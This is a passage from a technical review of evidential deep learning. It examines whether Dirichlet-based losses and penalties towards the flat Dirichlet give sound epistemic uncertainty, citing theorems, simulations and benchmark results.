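Bengs and colleagues also simulated between 10 and 100,000 coin tosses and searched mixtures of two Dirichlets for the distribution that minimised the penalised loss, with the Brier score as L₁. To measure the distribution's spread, they divided the range of possible heads probabilities into 1,000 bins and computed the entropy in bits. The entropy is 0 when all the probability is in one bin and 9.967 when the distribution is uniform. The table gives their averages over ten runs with a fair coin.

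| λ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.382 | 6.530 | 4.869 | 3.441 | 1.575 |
| 1 | 9.615 | 8.189 | 6.430 | 4.935 | 3.215 |
| 10 | 9.958 | 9.678 | 8.190 | 6.530 | 4.870 |

The first row agrees with the first theorem. Bengs and colleagues read the last row as support for the second theorem, because the distribution is still far from a point mass after 100,000 tosses.

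However, the rows with a positive λ cannot come from the loss in the theorems. That loss includes the penalty for every toss, so its average over the tosses depends on the data only through the share of heads. More tosses with the same share would leave the minimiser unchanged, so for λ = 10 the entropy would stay close to 9.967 at every N, but it falls to 4.870.

The reported entropies depend almost entirely on the ratio λ/N. For example, the entropy is 8.190 for λ = 10 and N = 1,000, and 8.189 for λ = 1 and N = 100. Adding the penalty once to the summed loss, rather than once per toss, would produce this pattern. If the loss is the squared error of the heads probability, the minimiser is then close to a normal distribution with variance λ/(2N). For λ = 10 and N = 100,000, that distribution has an entropy of 4.869 bits, almost exactly the reported value. Only the results for λ = 0.00001,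 which are 0 at every N, do not fit this pattern.

The difference matters because Bayesian statistics prescribes a single penalty. Bengs and colleagues themselves cite the result that a Bayesian posterior minimises a loss on the data plus its KL divergence from the prior. With one penalty for the whole dataset, the spread converges to zero as N grows, so both requirements hold. This convergence is slow when the penalty is heavy, which explains the value of 4.870.

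A Dirichlet network does not get this benefit from ordinary training, because it makes a separate prediction for each training input, and each prediction has its own penalty and usually one label. If 1,000 similar photographs share one prediction, the loss includes 1,000 labels but also 1,000 penalties. The relevant theorem for networks is therefore the one with a penalty on every example, which the simulation does not test.

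The simulation does support another of their objections, that the reported uncertainty depends on the choice of first-order loss. With λ = 10 and N = 100,000, the entropy was almost the same for the fair coin (4.870) as for a coin that landed heads 5% of the time (4.851). The counts determine the second coin's probability more accurately, so a Bayesian posterior for it would be less than half as wide. The Brier score does not reflect this difference because it penalises an error of a given size equally at 5% and at 50%.

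### Could some other loss work?

The 2022 theorems covered only losses that researchers had already proposed. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether any loss could do for second-order predictions what proper scoring rules do for first-order ones. Suppose that a learner's actual belief about the class probabilities is the distribution Q, and that the learner reports Q̂. The expected loss, by the learner's own lights, is

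S₂(Q̂, Q) = E_{p∼Q} E_{Y∼p}[L₂(Q̂, Y)].

Class probabilities p are drawn from Q, a label Y is drawn from p, and the loss scores the prediction Q̂ against Y. The loss is a proper second-order scoring rule if predicting Q̂ = Q minimises its expected value, and strictly proper if no other prediction does.

No strictly proper rule can exist, because the expected loss depends on Q only through its mean, m. A label drawn in these two steps is class k with probability mₖ, so the expected loss of reporting Q̂ is Σₖ mₖ × L₂(Q̂, k). Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(50, 50, 50) have the same mean, so someone who believes the first and someone who believes the second have the same expected loss for every possible report. No loss can therefore make honest reporting the unique best choice for both.

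Bengs and colleagues' theorem is more complicated because it is also meant to exclude rules that are proper but not strictly proper. It covers two kinds of loss. The first is nearly continuous and falls exactly when the mean gives more probability to the observed label. The second treats errors on different classes about equally and is sometimes lower for a prediction whose mean gives the observed label less probability, as happens with a strong penalty towards the flat Dirichlet.

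The part about the first kind is too strong as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction meets that part's conditions but is still proper, because the expected loss is lowest whenever the reported mean is correct. This exception does not help train a Dirichlet network, though. The squared error of the mean gives Dir(1, 1) and Dir(50, 50) the same loss, so, like cross-entropy on the mean, it does not determine the precision.

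Shen and colleagues raise a different objection. They consider the 2023 result of limited relevance because it concerns only losses that compare a prediction with a label, and one can also train a network to match a target distribution. The KL divergence between a predicted Dirichlet and a target Dirichlet depends on the spread of both, so it can teach the network how uncertain to be if the target comes from a source other than the labels, such as the predictions of several separately trained models.

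The objection is less convincing for ordinary evidential losses. Shen and colleagues show that many of them are also KL divergences from a target, but that target is a Dirichlet built from the single observed label and a number chosen in advance. Each such loss is still a function L₂(Q, y) of a prediction and a label, so the calculation above applies. The spread the network learns comes from the chosen number.

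### Comparison with retrained classifiers

Jürgens and colleagues propose a reference distribution for measuring how wrong a network's uncertainty is. It is the distribution of class probabilities that ordinary classifiers would predict for an input x if each were trained on a new set of N examples from the same source. Its spread shows how much the prediction at x depends on the particular examples collected. Jürgens and colleagues argue that a second-order prediction should come close to this distribution.

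For the coin with a 70% chance of heads, the ordinary classifier predicts the observed share of heads. This share has a standard deviation of 0.14 over repeated sets of 10 tosses and 0.005 over repeated sets of 10,000. The reference distribution therefore narrows with more data and its spread tends to zero, which meets both requirements of Bengs and colleagues.

Jürgens and colleagues prove two theorems about averaged losses. Without a penalty, if the first-order loss is convex and the network is flexible enough, the network can minimise the training loss by outputting a point mass at every training input. With limited data, the reference distribution is wider than a point mass.

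The second theorem covers losses that penalise departure from a fixed distribution, such as the flat Dirichlet. For any source of data, the prediction differs from the reference distribution for some λ and some input. The theorem does not rule out a well-chosen λ that works. The fixed optimum that Shen and colleagues derived strengthens the case, because the reference distribution narrows as N grows and the optimum does not. A λ that gives the right spread for 1,000 examples therefore gives too much spread for 100,000.

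The proof rewrites the penalty as a constraint. Minimising the loss with a given λ is the same as minimising the unpenalised loss while keeping the total penalty over the training inputs below some limit. Jürgens and colleagues call this limit an "uncertainty budget", although with a penalty towards the flat Dirichlet it caps the predictions' total certainty. Whoever chooses λ sets the budget, and the labels affect only how the network divides it among the training inputs.

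They tested the theory on the two-class problem used in the 40 training runs. At input x, the true probability of the positive class was 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx), and the training inputs all lay between 0 and 0.5, where this probability ranges from 0.5 to 0.9. They approximated the reference distribution by training an ordinary small network on each of 100 resampled datasets. For comparison, they trained second-order networks of the same design on single datasets of 100, 500 and 1,000 examples.

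Without a penalty, the averaged loss gave intervals so narrow that the prediction was almost a point mass. A penalty with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from those of the reference distribution. The difference was largest for inputs above 0.5, where there was no training data.

Jürgens and colleagues then measured the gap at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. They used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The gap was relatively large both inside and outside the training range for all six values of λ they tried, from 0 to 0.5. A regression experiment with a cubic curve also gave poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty, although the mean predictions were accurate.

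These experiments had to use very small networks and artificial data because computing the reference distribution requires fresh datasets from a known source. The reference distribution is also a debatable standard. Jürgens and colleagues describe it as a pragmatic choice rather than the true epistemic uncertainty, since it depends on the architecture, the loss and the optimiser.

The reference distribution is an especially debatable standard for unfamiliar inputs. If networks trained on different datasets extrapolate in the same way, their predictions agree far from the data, so the reference distribution is narrow there. A Dirichlet network could then match it exactly and still be confident about an input unlike anything in its training set.

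### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

Most of these results describe predictions where there are labels. The coin example has no unfamiliar inputs, and Jürgens and colleagues prove that the collapse to a point mass happens at the training inputs. The optimum that Shen and colleagues derive applies to inputs drawn from the training distribution. Only the experiment on the interval from 0 to 1 includes a region without data.

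A point mass is also less of a problem for detecting OOD inputs than for measuring epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited data, it is the correct prediction on familiar inputs, and the second requirement demands it. A network that was far too certain on every familiar photograph could still detect unfamiliar ones perfectly if its predictions on those were even slightly flatter. The same is true of a network whose uncertainty stays at a level fixed by λ. Jürgens and colleagues accept this point. Their criticism concerns the amount of uncertainty, whereas detection only requires ranking inputs by it.

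Neither the averaged loss nor a fixed penalty on each example trains a Dirichlet network to lower its precision where data are sparse. The averaged loss raises the precision at every training input, whether the training set contains ten similar examples or ten thousand. With a fixed penalty on each example, the optimal precision is the same in both cases. The results therefore rule out one way the network might learn to give flat predictions on unfamiliar inputs, in which it learns to be less certain where it has fewer relevant labels and extends that pattern to inputs for which it has none.

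## The view that a penalty towards the flat Dirichlet supplies the uncertainty

Evidential training treats the flat Dirichlet, which represents complete ignorance, as the default, and the loss penalises the network for departing from it. A departure is worthwhile only if it helps to predict the labels, so the network should produce evidence where the training data justify it and keep its predictions flat everywhere else. If this works, nobody has to show the network how uncertain to be, because it defaults to complete uncertainty when it has no evidence.

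Ulmer and colleagues define evidential deep learning as a family of methods meant to let a network fall back on a uniform prior for unknown inputs. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes high uncertainty away from the training data as an intended effect of the flat prior and the penalty.

Sensoy and colleagues explain how this could happen in a network trained on handwritten digits. The network may learn to treat a large circle as evidence for a zero. Some sixes contain a similar circle, and training on them reduces the evidence the network draws from it. If there are only a few such sixes, however, the network may reach a lower average loss by keeping the misleading evidence. The penalty is meant to remove that evidence, so that the total shrinks to zero for any image the network cannot classify correctly. An unfamiliar image with none of the patterns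 the network relies on would then also receive no evidence.

### The original evidential loss

Sensoy and colleagues considered three losses for fitting the labels: the cross-entropy of the mean, the averaged cross-entropy and the averaged squared error. They chose the squared error because the other two produced excessive evidence and trained less stably. With p̂ₖ = αₖ/α₀ as the predicted probability of class k, and yₖ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the full loss for one training example is

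L = Σₖ (yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + Σₖ p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(α₀ + 1) + λₜ × KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

The first sum is the squared error of the mean, and the second is the variance of the predicted Dirichlet. The variance is smaller than the squared error for every class, which Sensoy and colleagues take as a guarantee that fitting the label has priority over reducing the variance.

The last term is the penalty. The parameters α̃ are the network's parameters with the correct class's value reset to 1, so the penalty ignores evidence for the correct class. Its weight is λₜ = min(1, t/10), where t counts the passes through the training data. The weight starts small because the network misclassifies most images at first, and a full penalty could push it to flat predictions before it had learned to classify them.

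The ten-class output (41, 1, …, 1) has evidence of 40 for the first class. If that class is correct, the squared error and variance add up to 0.04 and the penalty is zero. If another class is correct, they add up to 1.64 and the penalty is 13.4 at full weight. A flat prediction has a loss of 0.98 in either case. Compared with the flat prediction, this output therefore lowers the loss by 0.94 if the evidence is justified and raises it by about 14 if it is misplaced.

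### The original results on unfamiliar images

The first tests looked very favourable. Sensoy and colleagues trained a small image classifier on the MNIST digits and showed it letters from the notMNIST dataset. They also trained a larger version on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and tested it on the other five. In both cases, the entropy of the evidential network's mean prediction was much closer to the maximum than that of an ordinary classifier, a dropout network, an ensemble or several Bayesian networks. The evidential network was only slightly less accurate on familiar classes, classifying 99.3% of the digits and 83% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, against 99.5% and 84% for the best of the others.

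They also rotated a handwritten 1 step by step. The ordinary classifier confidently called it a 2 and later a 5, whereas the evidential network became much more uncertain once the rotation passed about 50 degrees.

In 2018 these were good reasons to take the method seriously, but they are weak evidence that its outputs are flat specifically on unfamiliar inputs. The entropy curves cover only unfamiliar images, so a network that was less certain about every input would also look better. Sensoy and colleagues also showed that accuracy on familiar images rose when the network rejected its most uncertain predictions, but they reported no AUROC for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones. To put all the methods on the same scale, they measured uncertainty by the entropy of the mean, which does not depend on the Dirichlet's precision.

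### Belief matching and the uncertain cross-entropy

Two groups arrived at a similar loss from Bayesian statistics. Joo, Chung and Seo (2020), in *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability*, call their method belief matching. They update a prior Dirichlet for each input with the counts of the labels observed for that input, and train the network to match the resulting distribution. Nearly every training image is unique, so its prior is updated with only one label.

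One label hardly moves a flat prior when there are many classes. With 100 classes, it raises the probability of the observed class from 1% to about 2%. Joo and colleagues could have made the prior weaker by giving it parameters close to zero, but the gradients become enormous there and training fails. They kept the flat prior and reduced the weight of the penalty instead:

L = ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y) + λ × KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

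The first two terms are the averaged cross-entropy, also called the uncertain cross-entropy, which Ulmer and colleagues trace to Biloš and colleagues (2019). On its own, this loss drives the prediction towards a point mass. The penalty here applies to every class, including the correct one, unlike the penalty of Sensoy and colleagues.

Joo and colleagues calculated the optimum for a single label. The correct class gets a parameter of 1 + 1/λ and every other class gets 1. They used values of λ between 0.01 and 0.0001, so one label counts as 100 to 10,000 observations.

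They justify this by pointing out that the ratios between the parameters are the same as under a weak prior. For three classes and λ = 0.01, the optimum is (101, 1, 1). Multiplying it by λ gives (1.01, 0.01, 0.01), which is the exact posterior after one label under the prior Dir(0.01, 0.01, 0.01). Both give the first class a probability of 98.1%, but the standard deviation of that probability is 0.014 under the optimum and 0.097 under the posterior. The rescaling preserves the class probabilities but not the epistemic uncertainty, which is what a Dirichlet network is supposed to add.

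The method improves the class probabilities. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the error rate of one standard network from 26.4% to 24.2%. In a larger network, it reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13.5 to 4.3 percentage points, and removing the penalty raised the error rate from 23.9% to 24.7%. When Joo and colleagues showed the larger network photographs of house numbers, the entropies of its mean predictions formed a clear peak near the maximum, which neither an ensemble nor dropout produced. But the Dirichlet parameters (101, 1, 1) and (1.01, 0.01, 0.01) give the same entropy, so this test cannot show whether the precision is right.

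Posterior Networks use the same loss in a different notation. In *Posterior Network*, Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) subtract λ times the differential entropy of the predicted Dirichlet from the uncertain cross-entropy. For a fixed number of classes, this term differs from the penalty in belief matching only by a constant. They set λ to 0.00001 and found that the results depended little on its value.

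They did not expect the loss alone to produce flat predictions on unfamiliar inputs. They warn that if a network outputs the concentration parameters directly, it can give any values for inputs it has not seen, so they compute the evidence from a density model.

### The Dirichlet that minimises the loss

Shen and colleagues worked out what networks learn from these losses. Take a familiar input x whose true class probabilities are η(x), and let Q be the distribution the network predicts for it. If the label is class k, the loss of belief matching is

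E_{p∼Q}[−ln pₖ] + λ × KL(Q ‖ flat).

Dividing by λ does not change which Q is best. Writing out the KL divergence then gives

E_{p∼Q}[ln Q(p) − ln flat(p) − (1/λ) × ln pₖ].

The last two terms are minus the logarithm of flat(p) × pₖ^(1/λ). In a Dirichlet density, pₖ has the exponent αₖ − 1, so multiplying by pₖ^(1/λ) adds 1/λ to αₖ. Apart from a constant, the whole expression is therefore the KL divergence between Q and a Dirichlet with parameter 1 + 1/λ for class k and 1 for the others. This Dirichlet is the optimum that Joo and colleagues had found.

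This identity is the core of Theorem 4.1 of Shen and colleagues. The theorem shows that belief matching, Posterior Networks and the later version of Prior Networks all train towards the same kind of target on familiar inputs, although researchers derived them from variational inference, belief updating and hand-picked targets. Prior Networks also add a term for OOD examples. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same identity to argue for a Bayesian reading of evidential learning, so both supporters and critics accept it.

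Different copies of a familiar input can have different labels, so the next step is to average over them. Class k occurs with probability ηₖ(x), and the average is

E_{p∼Q}[ln Q(p) − ln flat(p) − (1/λ) × Σₖ ηₖ(x) ln pₖ].

By the same reasoning, this is the KL divergence between Q and a Dirichlet to which each class has contributed ηₖ(x)/λ, plus a constant. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the unique minimum is

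αₖ(x) = 1 + ηₖ(x)/λ.

If the prior is a different Dirichlet, its parameters replace the 1. Theorem 5.1 of Shen and colleagues states the general result, which also covers other ways of fitting the labels.

The precision at the optimum is K + 1/λ, so it depends only on the number of classes K and the regularisation weight λ. The table gives the optimum for a familiar input with η = (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy, in nats, of class probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. Its true value for this input is 0.39.

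| λ | Optimal parameters | Precision | Mean, first class | Vacuity | Aleatoric uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.9, 1.05, 1.05) | 4 | 47.5% | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | (10, 1.5, 1.5) | 13 | 76.9% | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | (91, 6, 6) | 103 | 88.3% | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.009 |
| 0.001 | (901, 51, 51) | 1,003 | 89.8% | 0.003 | 0.40 | 0.001 |

With λ = 0.01, the optimum is (91, 6, 6) whether the network was trained on a thousand relevant examples or a billion. With λ = 1, the optimum is nearly flat even on an input that the training data covers well, since its mutual information is only slightly below the flat Dirichlet's 0.265.

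A large λ also distorts the class probabilities by pulling the Dirichlet's mean towards one third per class. *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) objects to the penalty for this reason, arguing that it confuses uncertainty with having no preference between the classes. A small λ nearly removes the distortion, but then the predicted Dirichlet is as concentrated as if it were based on a great deal of data.

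### A count that does not count

The optimum looks like the Bayesian label count, with 1/λ in place of the number of labels. If exactly n labels were relevant to an input, setting λ = 1/n would give the Bayesian answer for that input. But n differs between inputs, and the loss has a single λ.

The original argument requires evidence to be low where data are scarce. The penalty does not have this effect, because each additional example adds its own penalty term to the loss along with the term for its label.

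### What happens where there are no training inputs

The penalty, like the rest of the average loss, covers only the training inputs, so the network is not penalised for departing from the flat Dirichlet on other inputs.

We can turn an ordinary classifier with predicted class probabilities q(x) into a Dirichlet network by setting αₖ(x) = 1 + qₖ(x)/λ. If q(x) is correct on familiar inputs, this network reaches the lowest possible loss. But its precision is K + 1/λ on every input, including random noise. With three classes and λ = 0.01, the precision is 103 everywhere. A second network that matched it on familiar inputs and was flat on all others would have the same loss.

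Supporters have a better argument based on the network's initial outputs. Joo and colleagues note that standard network designs keep the average logit near zero at first, so exponential outputs begin near 1. Such a network therefore starts out predicting a roughly flat Dirichlet for every input. Training has to raise the precision at the training inputs, but it may stay low elsewhere.

That depends on how the change generalises. All inputs share the same weights, and the optimal precision is the same at every training input, so confining the increase to regions with data would not lower the training loss. Sensoy and colleagues' explanation that evidence comes from recognised patterns has a similar weakness, because a pattern such as a circle also occurs in letters. Whether an unfamiliar image produces evidence depends on the image and the learned features, and the penalty is computed only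 on training images.

### Experiments on familiar and unfamiliar inputs

The formula explains why epistemic uncertainty hardly changed when Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on more and more images. They tested belief matching, a Prior Network, a Posterior Network and its successor, the Natural Posterior Network, and found the same pattern with synthetic points from a few clusters in the plane.

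They then varied λ and found that the aleatoric uncertainty changed with it, both on images and on the artificial points, as the formula predicts. Aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be a property of the data, so it should not depend on a setting of the training procedure.

Shen and colleagues also used artificial points to examine regions without training data. They drew 1,000 training points from three round clusters, one per class, trained small networks on them and mapped the differential entropy of the predictions across the plane. With belief matching, the entropy did not distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them. To check whether the belief matching loss was responsible, they replaced it with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's Dirichlet parameters and the logarithms of the single-label target's parameters (1 + 1/λ for the correct class and 1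 for the others). This did not improve the map.

The Prior Network, which had OOD examples, and the two networks with density models did better on the same points. Shen and colleagues conclude that such additions matter more than the choice of evidential loss.

One map of a toy problem shows that the penalty can fail, but not how often. In the Iris demonstration by Ulmer and colleagues, an evidential network trained without OOD examples gave an almost flat prediction at a point far from all the flowers. The two results are compatible because the loss does not determine the predictions in regions without training data. For the same reason, the failure is compatible with results on image benchmarks, where belief matching often gives unfamiliar images higher uncertainty than familiar ones.

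### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 5.1 describes the best possible network trained on unlimited data, whereas real networks are imperfect and trained on limited data. Limited data alone need not lower the precision. Suppose there are three classes, λ = 0.01, every training image is unique, and the network is flexible enough to fit each label. The optimal Dirichlet parameters at each image are then 101 for the labelled class and 1 for each of the other two, which gives a precision of 103, as before.

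Imperfect training could matter more. Shen and colleagues stopped training early, when results on held-out data no longer improved. A network that has not reached the optimum may still assign less evidence to inputs that are hard to fit, and it may extend this pattern to unfamiliar inputs. Any such benefit would depend on how training proceeds before the optimum, because the pattern is gone once the network reaches it.

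The squared error that Sensoy and colleagues use has no closed-form optimum. With a penalty on all classes, the ideal distribution would be a normal distribution centred on the true class probabilities and cut off at the edges of the simplex, and λ would set its width. No Dirichlet has this shape, so a Dirichlet network can at best output the closest Dirichlet. The number of training examples does not affect this target either.

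A more serious limitation is that Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified version of the original penalty. Their version applies to all the Dirichlet parameters, whereas the original leaves out the evidence for the correct class. As *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) observes, the original penalty mainly discourages evidence for wrong classes. Their theorem therefore does not cover the original evidential deep learning loss.

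One can work out the optimum for simple cases directly. Suppose there are two classes, unlimited data and a full penalty weight of 1:

- If the label is always the first class, evidence for that class is free of any penalty and always reduces the loss. The optimal precision is infinite.
- If 90% of the labels are the first class, the optimum is about Dir(5.35, 1), with a precision just above 6 and a vacuity of 0.31.
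- If the labels are evenly split, the optimum is about Dir(1.12, 1.12), with a precision of 2.24 and a vacuity of 0.89.

All three inputs are equally familiar, so the ideal output is sharp for all of them. Under the original loss, the precision instead reflects how well the labels agree. Sensoy and colleagues wanted evidence to vanish when the network cannot classify an input correctly, and this behaviour fits that aim, but it means vacuity mixes aleatoric with epistemic uncertainty. A familiar input whose classes overlap evenly has a vacuity of 0.89, only slightly below the 1 that an unfamiliar input would have if the network's prediction were perfectly flat.

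Researchers still use the original loss and choose the penalty weight separately for each dataset. In their 2026 benchmark, Hofman and colleagues took 100 passes through the training data to raise the weight to 1 for CIFAR-10, and five passes to raise it to 0.01 for ImageNet.

Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, blame the missing penalty on the correct class for much of the overconfidence of evidential networks. They argue that a network can lower its loss by inflating its features and weights, and then assigns large amounts of evidence even to random noise. Their remedy includes extending the penalty to all classes. This makes the optimal evidence finite again, but Theorem 5.1 then applies to the loss, so the optimum for a familiar input does not depend on how many examples the network has seen.

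## Revised evidential losses and what they change

Some researchers accept that the first evidential losses work badly but think they can be repaired without OOD examples. They disagree about whether the fault lies in vanishing gradients, the penalty, or the Dirichlet distribution itself. With every repair, the networks are still trained only on labelled, familiar inputs, so improving their predictions on those inputs need not make them flatter on unfamiliar ones.

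### Training images with zero evidence

In *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples*, Pandey and Yu (2023) address low accuracy in evidential networks. A network with ReLU outputs, trained with the averaged squared error, classified only 36% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly, almost 40 percentage points fewer than an ordinary softmax classifier. They traced the gap to training images for which the network outputs no evidence for any class. For such an image, the gradient of the loss is zero, so the network learns nothing from its label.

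The problem arises where the network converts logits into evidence. The gradient with respect to a logit zₖ is the gradient with respect to the evidence eₖ, multiplied by the slope of the conversion. ReLU has a slope of 0 for every negative logit. Softplus, which is ln(1 + exp(z)), and the exponential both have slopes that approach 0 as the logit falls. (The exponential here gives the evidence, so αₖ = exp(zₖ) + 1.)

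Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and all three logits are −2. With exponential evidence, each eₖ is 0.135, each αₖ is 1.135 and the precision is 3.406. The cross-entropy of the mean is ln α₀ − ln α₁, and its gradient with respect to the correct logit is

(1/α₀ − 1/α₁) × e₁ = (0.294 − 0.881) × 0.135 = −0.079.

The gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises the correct logit, but slowly. With ReLU, every αₖ is 1 and the bracket is 1/3 − 1 = −0.667, but ReLU's slope is 0, so the logit does not change. A softmax classifier would have the full gradient of −0.667.

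Pandey and Yu add the term −v × ln e₁ to the loss, where v is the vacuity, treated as a constant when computing gradients. With exponential evidence, ln e₁ is the logit z₁, so the term contributes a gradient of −v. In the example, that gradient is −0.88, about eleven times the gradient of the original loss. The table gives the gradient with respect to the correct logit when all three logits are equal.

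| All three logits | Softmax | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | Added term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.667 | −0.222 | −0.188 | −0.587 | −0.119 |
| −2 | −0.667 | 0 | −0.071 | −0.079 | −0.881 |
| −6 | −0.667 | 0 | −0.002 | −0.002 | −0.998 |

Replacing ReLU with the exponential therefore only partly solves the problem. The usual penalty cannot help, because it never raises the evidence for the correct class.

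In a test with four handwritten digits, a ReLU network learned two of them, gave the other two zero evidence and was still at 50% accuracy after 100 iterations. A softmax network learned all four. Pandey and Yu then trained on CIFAR-100 with the full penalty and counted the training images with an average evidence of at most 0.01 per class. The count was 50,000 (the whole training set) with ReLU, 48,318 with the exponential, 29,483 with softplus and 30 with the added term. With the averaged squared error, the term raised an exponential network's test accuracy from 43.0% to 75.7%.

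This is good evidence that the fault is real and that the term fixes it. But the network should output zero evidence for an unfamiliar image, and the term only raises evidence on training images. When Pandey and Yu tested their CIFAR-100 networks on SVHN house numbers, average vacuity was 0.768 without the term and 0.755 with it. On familiar test images it fell further, from 0.323 to 0.273, so the AUROC rose slightly, from 88.0% to 88.3%, even though the OOD predictions became slightly less flat. With 100 classes, a vacuity of 0.755 corresponds to a total evidence of about 32.

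Pandey, Choi and Yu extended the method in December 2025, in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*. They apply the added term directly to the correct logit, so it works with other activations, and switch it off once that logit is positive. The gains were largest with little training data. With five training images for each of the 100 classes, accuracy rose from 49.1% to 77.0% for exponential outputs, and the AUROC against SVHN rose from 63.3% to 88.2%. The AUROC was calculated from one minus the highest class probability, so it does not show whether the Dirichlet precision was right.

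The experiments also showed that vacuity still depends heavily on the old penalty. Without it, vacuity stayed low even as adversarial changes to the test images grew stronger. With a large penalty, vacuity rose but accuracy fell.

### Evidence for more than one class

A photograph may show both a dog and a cat but have only the label "dog". The original loss then penalises all evidence for "cat". Deng, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* that this penalty makes networks underestimate the ambiguity of such images.

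"Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning" weights the squared errors by the Fisher information matrix of the predicted Dirichlet, which measures how much information a sampled vector of class probabilities carries about the concentration parameters αₖ. Each αₖ is the evidence for class k plus one, and α₀ is their sum. The matrix has ψ′(αₖ) on its diagonal, with ψ′(α₀) subtracted from every entry, where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. Since ψ′ falls as its argument grows, errors count less for classes with more evidence. For a class with no evidence, ψ′(1) is 1.64, and for a class with evidence of 40, ψ′(41) is 0.025. The network can therefore keep its evidence for the second class while adding little to the weighted error. A further term, minus the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, grows with the evidence and discourages excessive evidence.

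Both changes are computed on training images. They could help a network distinguish ambiguity from ignorance on labelled images, but they do not determine its evidence on other inputs.

### Dropping the penalty

Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, remove the penalty altogether. They argue that some evidence for a wrong class is often justified, as when a badly written 3 resembles an 8. They also remove the variance term from the averaged squared error, because that term rewards ever greater precision.

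The third change replaces the 1 added to the evidence in αₖ = eₖ + 1 with a constant c, chosen on validation data. With 100 classes and c = 1, evidence of 100 for one class and none for the rest gives that class a probability of 101/200, or about 50%. With c = 0.1, the probability is 91%. Vacuity becomes cK/α₀, so it still equals 1 when there is no evidence.

However, the Dirichlet is then no longer flat when there is no evidence. Chen and colleagues chose c = 0.8 for CIFAR-10 and c = 0.1 for MNIST. At c = 0.1, this density is concentrated near the corners of the simplex, so a vacuity of 1 no longer indicates a flat density.

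The remaining loss is the squared error of the mean, which does not limit the evidence. The measurements below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Detection is the average area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) over six OOD datasets, a ranking score for which 100% is also perfect. The last column is the vacuity computed from the average OOD evidence, not the average vacuity.

| Loss | Evidence, familiar images | Evidence, OOD images | AUPR | Vacuity at the average OOD evidence |
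|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 285 | 29 | 82.3% | 0.26 |
| Original without the penalty | 1,172 | 471 | 84.5% | 0.02 |
| c = 0.8, no variance term, penalty kept | 70 | 9.5 | 83.7% | 0.46 |
| c = 0.8, no variance term, no penalty | 861 | 302 | 85.5% | 0.03 |

The version that Chen and colleagues recommend, in the last row, has the best detection score, but its average OOD evidence is about ten times that of the original loss. Removing the penalty improves detection and moves the OOD outputs much further from flat. A few images with very high evidence could inflate these averages, but even so, the network does not generally give flat predictions on unfamiliar images.

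Chen and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of evidential learning to how the network computes its class probabilities. With the squared error of the mean, a softmax classifier had an AUPR of 81.3%. Replacing the exponential with softplus raised this to 83.5%, and then adding the constant c raised it to 85.5%. They argue that a softmax discards the overall size of the logits, whereas softplus and the added constant preserve some of it. This could explain why logit size helps with ranking, but it gives no reason to expect small logits on unfamiliar images.

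The penalty still helped to detect CIFAR-10 test images with strong added noise. The AUPR was 93.5% with the penalty and 89.8% without it.

In their comparison, Fisher weighting had mixed results. On CIFAR-10, its average AUPR was 82.0%, slightly below that of the original loss. In a task with five classes and five training images per class, it raised the AUPR from 76.5% to 82.5%, with vacuity as the score.

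### Replacing the Dirichlet

A Dirichlet with all its parameters above 1 has a single peak, so it cannot represent the belief that an image is either clearly a 4 or clearly a 9, without knowing which. Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, consider this restriction the main fault. They trained an original evidential network on a mixture of clean and ambiguous digits, and its epistemic uncertainty for the ambiguous digits overlapped substantially with its uncertainty for pictures of clothing.

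Besides the parameters α, their network outputs a vector of class weights q, computed with a softmax, and a positive number τ. The prediction is a mixture of K Dirichlets. The k-th has weight qₖ and parameters α, with τ added to αₖ. For example, α = (1, 1, 1), τ = 20 and q = (0.5, 0.5, 0) give an equal mixture of Dir(21, 1, 1) and Dir(1, 21, 1), which has peaks at two corners. If τ = 1 and qₖ = αₖ/α₀, the mixture reduces to the ordinary Dirichlet with parameters α.

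The loss is the averaged squared error plus the squared error of q, with no penalty towards the flat Dirichlet. Yoon and Kim also use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. This affects predictions on unfamiliar inputs by limiting how fast the logits can change with distance from the training data. But the limit applies equally to rises and falls, so the evidence may still grow with that distance.

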